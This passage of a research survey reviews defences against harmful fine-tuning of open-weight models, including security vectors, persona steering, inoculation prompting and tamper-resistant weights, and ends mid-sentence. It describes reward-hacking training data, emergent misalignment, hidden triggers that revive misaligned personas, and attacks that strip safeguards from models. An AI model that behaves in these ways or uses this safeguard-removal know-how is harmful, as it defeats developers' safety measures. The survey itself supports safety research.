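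2. Continue with a min-min problem modelled on that of Huang and colleagues. For every step on the model's own weights, take several steps on the extra parameters, so that they keep working as the weights change.
3. Fine-tune the model on the customer's data with the extra parameters switched on but frozen.
4. Remove the extra parameters.

If θ stands for the model's weights and s for the security vectors, the third step is

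minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ + s; xᵢ, yᵢ)

and customers then use θ alone. On harmful examples, s has already made the loss small. On other examples, s should make little difference, so the model can still learn from them. A network trained on protected pictures relies on the noise and fails on pictures without it. Here the company wants that failure, because the harmful behaviour should disappear together with the vectors.

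Zhou and colleagues built the vectors from just 100 harmful examples from a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke language models. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 1,000 other examples from the same dataset. GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many answers received a 5. In ProfileQA, the harmless task, the model has to give facts about 100 invented people in a fixed format.

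| Fine-tuning data | Most harmful rating, ordinary fine-tuning | Most harmful rating, with security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| ProfileQA | 4% | 0% |
| ProfileQA and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The vectors did not stop useful learning. The model answered every ProfileQA question correctly, however much harmful data was in the mixture, and its general knowledge score stayed at about 46%. After training on the obedience examples, it called itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" but still refused to explain how to shoplift. Its school mathematics score, however, fell from 22.2% to 20.5% after training on the 1,000 harmful examples with vectors, and to 19.6% without them, so the harmful data, or the long training on it, still somewhat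 affected the weights.

The protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate five times the one they had used to build the vectors, but new vectors built at the higher rate restored it. The experiments measured only whether the model would answer harmful requests, which it was already able to do before its safety training was undone. They did not test whether the vectors would keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge it lacked.

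### Preventative steering

A simpler way to produce a behaviour temporarily is to add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts, and they call them persona vectors. In preventative steering, the protector adds the vector v during fine-tuning,

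h′ = h + c·v

where h is the activation and the coefficient c sets the strength. The protector then leaves it out when people use the model. The alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector during use.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared preventative steering with subtraction during use on a task where the unwanted trait is a side effect of useful learning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. New facts look much like invented ones to the model, so this training can also make it more likely to invent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. When the researchers steered just enough to bring invention back to its original level, accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction during use. Preventative steering therefore reduced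 the useful learning by 14 points. It had almost no effect on general knowledge, even when the training data was harmless.

General knowledge scores can miss other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of invented facts and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Steering against invention lowered that rate from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this drop probably reverses damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more compliant. Steering against flattery had smaller effects, some of them bad. Harmful requests to the Llama model succeeded slightly more often (11.9%, up from 8.2%), and Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in another test, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single training run.

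The steering also left much of the unwanted trait in place. At the highest strength Tang and colleagues tried, the scores for invention were still between 70% and 95%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, and the training data was also different.

### Inoculation prompting

The protector can also ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. In inoculation prompting, the protector adds an instruction requesting that behaviour to every training example, then drops the instruction after training. Two groups developed the method separately in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered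 other questions in English, often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. They suggest that a suitable instruction makes the examples less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change in general. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

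In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although it was trained only on programs that cheated.

The right wording is hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's habit of agreeing with wrong answers, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule could not help in a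 fifth case because the model did not follow the instructions at all. Their preliminary tests suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

Suppressing a behaviour doesn't always produce the desired one. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, the method rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim, even though it had looked successful in earlier tests.

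### Does the behaviour disappear?

A model may learn the unwanted behaviour but show it mainly when the prompt includes an instruction used in training. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models gave that answer no more than 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. With the instruction in the test prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

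A user can bring out the persona without knowing the exact training instruction. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so at rates from 0% to 90% among models that differed only in their random seeds. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it out. A different training instruction gave better results, and only prompts very close to it revived the behaviour.

Searching for similar wording would not find all the triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction. Across many prompts, a prompt's tendency to elicit misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the similarity between the model's internal state and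 its state during training, and 0.67 with the similarity between the prompt's wording and the instruction's.

The model relies on the training instruction much as a network relies on a shortcut in protected pictures. To test how much of the method's success this explains, Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. Some of these prompts also suppressed traits, so part of the benefit can come from any difference between the prompts in training and in use, though the researchers could not say how much. A fixed instruction sometimes suppressed the wanted trait as well. Replacing it with thousands of rewordings restored the wanted trait, but usually restored some of the unwanted one too.

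Showing the model good behaviour without the instruction helps. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, so filtering out the bad examples would have removed most of the data. They left the instruction off the clean 5%, gave these examples varied other prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training run. In all six test cases, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The benefit shrank if bad examples slipped into the clean group. The models still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly asked for it.

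### Extra parameters again

Anyone can type a trigger made of words, but they can't use parameters that the company has deleted. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore returned to a design close to security vectors. They train one LoRA module on the unwanted trait, freeze it, train a second module on the customer's task, and keep only the second. A frozen module with random values gave no protection, so the module has to contain the trait.

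The researchers found no hidden triggers with the basic version of their adapters in three test cases where inoculation prompting had left some. An automated search for harmful prompts found only ones that also worked on the original model, which the researchers regard as weak evidence. The basic version also lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and variants that kept more of it had more hidden triggers. Averaged over nine cases, the adapters balanced keeping the wanted trait and avoiding hidden triggers better than the older methods did, but the margins of error were too wide to show by how much.

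Adapters can also suppress behavior that a prompt can't bring out, either because the model refuses or because it lacks the ability. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use. The protector wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed, while the adapters let the model speak French without reliably learning to encode it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to blocking a new hazardous skill. But the skill was weak even without protection, since the decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 after 50,000 examples.

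### Who runs the training?

All these methods require someone to add the behaviour before training and remove it afterwards. A developer can do this when it trains its own model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can also do this, and Zhou and colleagues name such services as a use for security vectors. In such a service, the customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights.

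Such a company can keep the learning rate within the range for which it built the vectors, test the finished model, and block requests that contain a known trigger. But the customer still chooses the data, and could write harmful examples in a style or language that the vectors don't cover. Zhou and colleagues did not test the defence against customers who try this.

Once the weights are public, an outside trainer can fine-tune them without the vectors or the instruction. The loss on harmful examples is then high again, so the model learns from them as it would have without the defence. Protective noise added to an image stays with it when it is copied, but here the attacker supplies the data, so the protector cannot alter it.

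The developer cannot build the security vectors into the released model, because the model would then behave harmfully from the start. Publishing them as a separate file would help honest users fine-tune safely, but it would also give everyone a small download that switches on the harmful behaviour. Using inoculation while preparing a model for release may make the model misbehave less often by default, but it does not make the behaviour any harder to train in later.

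## Do resistant weights withstand training methods they were not built against?

Most of the evidence for weight-level defences comes from their designers, who also chose the attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two language-model defences: RepNoise, which pushes the features of harmful text towards noise, and TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks. They chose these two because both teams had clearly stated what their defences should withstand. Rosati and colleagues had reported that a RepNoise model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues, in their 2024 preprint, had reported that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning when tested against 28 "adversaries".

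### Repeating the published attacks

The original RepNoise tests always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, data and code but shuffled the examples differently in each of five runs. In two of the three settings they tested, the worst of the five RepNoise models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

They also repeated three of the published attacks on TAR's biosecurity model. According to the preprint, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions to about 45%. In the repeats, each attack raised accuracy above 60% in the best of five runs, not far below the original Llama model's score. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis by Zhang (2025), similarly found that TAR made the model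 more resistant than a model with no safeguard, but that the same attack could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

The published figures all fell within the range of the new results, so they were accurate reports of individual runs. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. An attacker facing a defence that stops 80% of attempts therefore needs about five attempts on average to succeed, which may still take little compute.

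Other small differences also mattered. The same attacks succeeded more often and more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a different implementation of the training software. They also studied why TAR had stopped one of the published TAR attacks, and found a minor change that made this unreliable attack work nearly every time. Covering every possible setting is difficult, but they suggest that understanding how a defence works can help testers find challenging test cases.

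Changing the question format, without any fine-tuning, showed that the first public version of TAR's biosecurity model still had much of the hazardous knowledge it seemed to have lost. The model scored about 25% on hazardous-knowledge questions in the standard test format, the same as guessing, but above 45% in a different format. Tamirisa and colleagues' retrained second version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

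Both versions had side effects that the original evaluation missed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama model scored 74.4% and the second TAR version scored 4.8%, mainly because it often wrote nonsense. The second version also answered 18.8% of the harmful requests in one refusal test, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The training that blocked hazardous biology had apparently damaged some of the model's earlier safety training.

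Qi and colleagues also question whether the two defences remove information, as their designers said. Training both models on harmless, unrelated data largely restored their blocked abilities, and such data could not have brought back knowledge that the models lacked.

### What a claim of resistance should include

Averaging results across attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of TAR's 28 adversaries were variations of one attack on one dataset. LoRA, which defeated TAR in the designers' tests, accounted for only two of the 28, so it had little effect on the average. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average for security.

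They compare a good claim of resistance to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of fine-tuning a model resists, for how long and in what share of repeated runs, and which kinds it doesn't resist. Researchers testing the claim should design attacks for that defence, repeat them with different random seeds, and measure harm and usefulness in several ways.

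A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still keep ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident, and Qi and colleagues count that as progress if the developer clearly states this limited goal. They also place these failures in a longer history of security research, including work by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on face recognition and by Hönig and colleagues on art, in which slightly different attacks also defeated the protections.

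### Many models and many attacks

Researchers have usually tested each defence with different attacks and different measures, so it is hard to tell which defence is best. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) therefore built a common set of tests and applied it to 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, of which seven were malicious and two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

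An automated search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, more than 7,500 trials in total. The researchers scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that complies with every request but is no longer capable enough to give useful answers. For example, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on general knowledge when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

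Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12, the clearest improvement of any defence, but its general-knowledge score was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a defence that disrupts the internal features behind harmful answers, kept general knowledge intact. It lowered harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

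Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Their results give a rough ranking:

- TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
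- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the general knowledge of the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Several designers had intended their defences for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a short attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it, Booster lowered the post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Every defended model still scored 0.82 or more for harmfulness after the full-strength attack. The short attack resembles an honest company's fine-tuning run with a few bad examples in its data, so a defence like Booster could be useful there, even though it doesn't stop someone who wants a harmful model.

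Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In preliminary tests with one kind of malicious fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. TamperBench's experiments are a limited test of TAR because they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's main purpose is to block hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that TAR did little to preserve refusals.

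### Changing one part of the attack at a time

A broad search can show that a defence fails without showing what it depended on. To investigate this, in November 2026 Li and colleagues started from the attack that each protector had simulated and changed one part at a time. They tested four immunization methods: IMMA, for image generators; MIMA, which extends IMMA to several artists' styles at once; condition-number immunization, for image classifiers; and CLAMP, which covers several kinds of model.

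Their main measure is the similarity gap ratio, which Zheng and Yeh had introduced with IMMA:

SGR = 100 × [U(original) − U(immunized)] / U(original)

U is the model's performance on the harmful task after the attacker fine-tunes it. If the original model reaches 0.80 and the immunized one 0.60, the ratio is 25. A ratio of 0 means immunization made no difference, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the original.

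For image generators, U measures how closely generated pictures resemble reference pictures in an artist's style. The ratio is an average over three measures of resemblance, which can differ a lot. When IMMA protected Van Gogh's style against the expected attack, the three ratios were 3.58, 21.42 and 27.88. An average of about 20 can therefore accompany a visible loss of the style, even though the number may look small.

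The table gives averages over five artists, calculated from the published results. Where Li and colleagues tested a change at several sizes, the table shows the results for the largest size.

| What the attacker changed | SGR with IMMA | SGR with CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| The source of the training pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| The captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Faint detail in the pictures | 12.6 | 23.5 |
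| All three of these together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| One training setting | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| The starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

CLAMP kept more of its protection than IMMA when only the data changed, but both lost most of it when the attacker changed a single training setting. A change that makes the original model learn worse could also produce a low ratio, so Li and colleagues checked for this. After the changes to the training setting and the starting weights, the original model's results stayed almost the same or got slightly worse, while the immunized models' results improved.

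The change to the starting weights left the model's outputs exactly as they were, so two models can give identical answers to every input and still differ in how easily someone can fine-tune them. A tester who examines only the answers cannot detect this difference. This kind of resistance depends on the particular weights released, and an attacker can replace them with other weights that produce the same outputs.

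MIMA did even worse. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists, and the mean ratio against the expected attack was 20.77. The ratio fell to 8.20 with different captions and to −5.30 with a different training setting. Under that setting, the immunized model imitated every artist in every group more closely than the original model did. The negative ratios varied considerably between runs, so they are stronger evidence that the protection had disappeared than that immunization reliably helps the attacker.

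Condition-number immunization is meant to slow training, so its success depends on the training algorithm. With a different standard algorithm, the ratio fell on all four image-classification tasks, including from 35.58 to 10.09 on one set of car photographs and from 5.61 to 0.93 on flowers. The method also depends on the protector's data. Li and colleagues immunized models with synthetic pictures, since a real protector may know the harmful task without having the attacker's photographs. When the attacker then trained on real photographs, the ratio was 6.45 for the same cars and −4.98 for flowers.

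CLAMP held up much better against the standard attack than against one that altered the text of the training requests. Three small language models defended with CLAMP gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of requests after the standard attack, and to between 59.84% and 82.34% after the altered one. For one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the published ratio implies that even the undefended version gave harmful answers only about 6% of the time after the standard attack. The altered data raised the undefended version's rate to nearly 58%. Part of CLAMP's apparent success therefore came from testing it against a weak attack.

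### A protector who expected the change

If a defence fails because the protector simulated the wrong attack, simulating the right one should help. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first immunized image generators with five different captions for each artist instead of one. The average ratio for IMMA was 18.8 when the attacker used one of these captions. When the attacker used a different kind, it was 8.8, compared with 9.1 without the extra captions, so they gave no measurable benefit against that kind. The five captions resembled one another more than they resembled the attacker's, and the protector had expected a change of caption but not this one.

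An analysis of the weights helps to explain the result. IMMA had amplified the model's response to one feature of the protector's captions by a factor of 58 to 111 across the five artists. For very similar text without that feature, the factor was 11 to 15. Most of the protector's optimisation had gone into this amplification, which was an easy way to defeat the simulated attack.

In the second test, the protector simulated the exact training setting the attacker would use. The average ratio was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP. Protectors who had simulated the usual setting got 6.8 and 20.6 against the same attacker, so knowing the setting did not improve protection and may have weakened it. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in general to overfitting, meaning that a defence works against the simulated attack but not against others. Overfitting alone does not explain this result, because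 the simulation and the attack had the same setting. This way of training may be harder to resist, or the immunization methods may have needed other adjustments to work with it.

### Overfitting to a stand-in

Someone protecting a dataset faces a similar problem, since noise that works against a surrogate model may fail against the outside trainer's model. For example, Wang, Ni and colleagues fitted noise to one set of pretrained weights, and it protected the data much less well when the trainer started from a different set.

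In their discussion of related work, Li and colleagues compare hidden abilities in immunized models with unlearnable data, but they do not compare these two kinds of overfitting. In some of their attacks, the attacker adds faint noise to pictures so that a model can learn from them, whereas with unlearnable data the defender adds noise to prevent learning. When the attacker's noise helps the immunized model but not the original, they infer that immunization had hidden an ability without removing it.

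Some weight-level defences failed after a change to one training setting, even though their designers knew the architecture and weights that every user of the released model would start from. People who protect datasets know neither, yet error-minimising noise generated with a ResNet-18 also worked against three other architectures under ordinary training.

A likely reason is that protective noise stays in the data throughout training. The network trains on the same shortcut in every epoch, so small differences in the training method may not matter much. A weight-level defence affects only the starting point, and every training step can move the model further from it. The protector therefore has to predict the whole course of training, including the effect of data the attacker hasn't chosen yet. Simulating more kinds of attack can help, as it did for TAR, and Casper and colleagues suggest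 that a more diverse set might make resistance generalise better. They also say that methods applied after pretraining may have a fundamental limit.

### Steps, money, data and skill

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for resistance. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computation and effort as possible measures. They report that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance that independent testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps. These figures are not directly comparable, because each step normally uses several examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. The difference in units doesn't explain every disagreement, because the original claim for TAR was resistance to 5,000 steps.

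A number of steps also means little without a comparison. If an undefended model becomes harmful after 10 steps and a defended one after 300, the defence has made the attack 30 times as long, but it may still be very cheap. Measuring the attack's cost in money would show this, if the figure included failed attempts and the search for settings that work. In TamperBench, the average score over all malicious attacks roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would need to do, and most defences barely changed it.

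Training data could be a larger obstacle than computation if the attacker needs expert material that is hard to find, though Casper and colleagues regard this as an open question. An attacker would not need such material against the defences that Qi and colleagues tested, because training on unrelated, harmless data restored much of what those defences had blocked.

An attacker's skill is harder to measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune with public software on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the full model, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to the original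 developer's. A defence might stop skilled developers but not professional teams, and a single figure for steps or dollars would not show this difference.

### Does a modest extra cost help?

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues argue that defences can only aim to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Whether a small added burden helps depends partly on how many people have to bear it.

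Suppose a defence raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $20 to $2,000. Many misusers might give up if each had to pay this, but one person can pay it and publish the modified model. If 10,000 people download that model, the cost is 20 cents each, and none of them needs to know how to fine-tune. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team could remove the safeguards and ordinary users could then simply run the new version. A breakable protection like Nightshade can still discourage companies if the cost of breaking it grows with the number of pictures, but the cost of removing a weight-level defence doesn't grow with the number of people who use the modified model.

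A weak defence can still be useful. Fine-tuning and running the largest open models already requires substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Even a weak defence might stop some groups that could otherwise barely manage the attack. Someone who has made a dangerous version may also prefer to keep it private, and websites that host models can remove harmful copies, although people can share them elsewhere. Even a few weeks between a model's release and the first public copy without safeguards could give others time to prepare.

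The argument is strongest for people who don't intend harm. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing input and output filters with open models, even though anyone can switch them off, because the filters prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. The same reasoning applies to a weight-level defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning. The results for CRL after harmless fine-tuning and for Booster after the mild attack suggest that some defences can provide this benefit, as long as they don't make the model much less useful.

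The case for resistant weights is weakest for harms so severe that a single successful attacker is too many. A defence that stops most attackers but not the most capable one may prevent very little of that harm, especially if that attacker shares the result. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do after release, and to report how uncertain they are about the durability of its safeguards. Under that rule, a developer could count a weight-level defence as a reason to release a dangerous model only with evidence that the defence would hold against such an actor. No independent test has provided that evidence so far.

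## Can resistance to training be proved?

A protection that passes every test may still fail against a training method that nobody has tried. A proof could cover untried methods too, but only under an assumption that limits the outside trainer. Existing proofs for data limit which weights the trainer may end up with, while those for weights limit how the trainer searches. One theorem about weights also rules out guarantees for a class of defences.

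### A certificate for unlearnable data

Wang and colleagues, who defined True Learnability as the best clean accuracy that any permitted weights can reach, also found a way to certify part of it. They train a surrogate model on the protected images and then examine networks with similar weights:

1. Add random noise to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Measure the altered network's accuracy on clean test images.
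3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results.

If 90% of these networks score 12% or less, another network drawn in the same way probably will too. But the outside trainer's weights will not be centred on the surrogate's. The certificate therefore also covers distributions centred up to η away from the surrogate's weights, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all the weights.

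Moving a normal distribution this far can change the probability of an event only by a limited amount. In the worst case, all the networks with high accuracy lie on the side towards which the distribution has moved. To allow for this and still have a guarantee with probability q, the protector reads off a stricter percentile from the original sample:

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, q̄ is 0.994. The protector finds the accuracy that 99.4% of the sampled networks do not exceed, with a small allowance for sampling error. A network drawn from any of the shifted distributions then has at least a 90% probability of staying at or below that accuracy. The calculation does not depend on how the trainer arrived at the weights, so it covers any training method that leads to weights in this region, including methods not yet invented.

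Wang and colleagues also designed noise to lower the bound. They solved the min-min problem of Huang and colleagues while randomly changing the surrogate's weights, so the noise had to keep the training loss low for many neighbouring networks. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 10.10% at a radius of 0.1 and 13.72% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 1, it was 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where guessing would give 1%. The method also works for text. For film reviews altered with the word replacements of Li, Liu and Gao, the bound was 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

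The older protections were almost as good by this measure. When Wang and colleagues trained a new surrogate on each protected version of CIFAR-10, the bound at a radius of 1 was 13.43% for their own noise, 13.65% for one-pixel shortcuts and 14.33% for error-minimising noise.

A low bound can also mean that the random changes broke the surrogate. With noise that Wang and colleagues optimised in the ordinary way, the bound was 9.02% for an ordinary surrogate and 15.17% for one trained to tolerate changes to its weights. The higher figure is more informative because more of the tolerant surrogate's randomly changed versions still work.

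### Why a trainer can leave the certified region

The certified region is small and hard to enlarge. With 1,000 samples, the protector cannot estimate percentiles much above 99.5%, which limits η to about 1.3 times σ in this set-up. A hundred times as many samples would only double the limit. A larger σ would also extend the radius, but it would break more of the sampled networks.

A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so a distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of only 0.0003 per weight. Wang and colleagues trained ten of these networks on the same protected images and found that corresponding weights typically differed by about 0.01 between runs. Over all the weights, this adds up to a distance of about 33.

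They argue that the certificate still covers these networks, because a difference of 0.01 is well within random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. This is true of each weight separately, but noise of that size on 11 million weights almost always adds up to a distance of about 830. Networks as close as 33 therefore make up a negligible share of the draws, and a guarantee that allows one draw in ten to exceed the bound provides little assurance about them.

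Trainers also search for weights that work instead of drawing them at random, and a few clean images can guide that search. Wang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on their own protected CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the clean training set. Its accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of the gain came within a distance of 1. Fine-tuning the surrogate the same way raised its accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. So although the certificate described the surrogate well, it was a poor description of the ordinarily trained network.

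This method is impractical as an attack because it needs so many clean images, but it shows that training on protected images produces bad weights that lie very close to good ones.

The trainer can also leave the region by choosing another architecture. In their survey of unlearnable data and machine unlearning, Zhang and colleagues tested the certified noise on CIFAR-10. It held a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 to 10% accuracy, but a small vision transformer reached about 75%, compared with 77.57% when trained on clean images.

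### Low accuracy with better weights nearby

Zhang and colleagues repeated the recovery test on six kinds of protective noise, again keeping the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. Accuracy recovered in every case, especially for adversarial examples, which fits the earlier finding that networks learn useful features from them. On the ImageNet subset, one-pixel shortcuts seemed to resist recovery better, but they had barely protected the images in the first place. A ResNet-18 trained on images with the shortcuts reached 56.86% accuracy, compared with 63.42% without them.

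The researchers call a protection "shallow" if the model does badly with its current weights but would do well with slightly different ones. They found the same weakness in machine unlearning. To test this, they made networks forget a whole class of images and compared them with a network retrained without that class.

Two of the methods largely undo earlier learning. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the unwanted class, and influence functions estimate how the weights would have differed without that class. After either method, small changes to the weights restored accuracy on a protected class almost to its level before unlearning.

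Fine-tuning on the remaining classes worked better. At a distance of 0.4, accuracy on the forgotten class stayed close to that of the retrained network, and at 0.8 it was even lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning goes deeper because it takes more steps on more data. But it was unreliable for forgetting only some images in a class. With a badly chosen learning rate, the network got better at recognising the clean originals of the protected images it was supposed to forget.

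A test on a language model had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on text protected with RegText, which inserts rare words tied to a label, and then tried to make the model forget three tasks. On one task, accuracy was 76.08% before unlearning and between 79% and 81% afterward, depending on the unlearning method. A model retrained without the task scored 66.07%. On another task, the model seemed to have forgotten, but modest changes to the weights restored its accuracy.

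Zhang and colleagues also extend the certificate of Wang and colleagues to certified unlearning. This kind of unlearning usually adds random noise during fine-tuning, so that the result is statistically hard to tell from a retrained model. For every set S of possible weights, it guarantees that

Pr[unlearned weights are in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained weights are in S] + ζ

and the same with the two models exchanged. The smaller ε and ζ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart.

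The protector certifies one reference model, which gives an upper and a lower limit on the accuracy of its neighbours. Suppose that retraining ends within a distance η of the reference model with probability p. Then unlearning does so with a probability of at least

e^−ε (p − ζ)

and the limits apply to the unlearned model too, so the protector doesn't have to certify every unlearned model separately. With p = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 57%.

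The result depends heavily on p. If the certified radius is 1 and separate training runs end with weights about 33 apart, as they did for Wang and colleagues, p is practically zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when retraining reliably leads back to nearly the same weights. It also assumes random changes, so it measures how shallow the forgetting is but doesn't limit what deliberate fine-tuning can achieve.

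### Curvature and the number of training steps

A guarantee for released weights has to cover the training process, because the outside trainer starts from the protected weights and supplies the data. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study how long this training takes, which depends on the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The higher the maximum curvature, L, the smaller the steps the trainer must take to keep training stable.

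The best general guarantee for methods that use only gradients comes from an algorithm by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. If the loss is convex and the starting weights are a distance D from the best ones, the algorithm gets within ε of the lowest loss after

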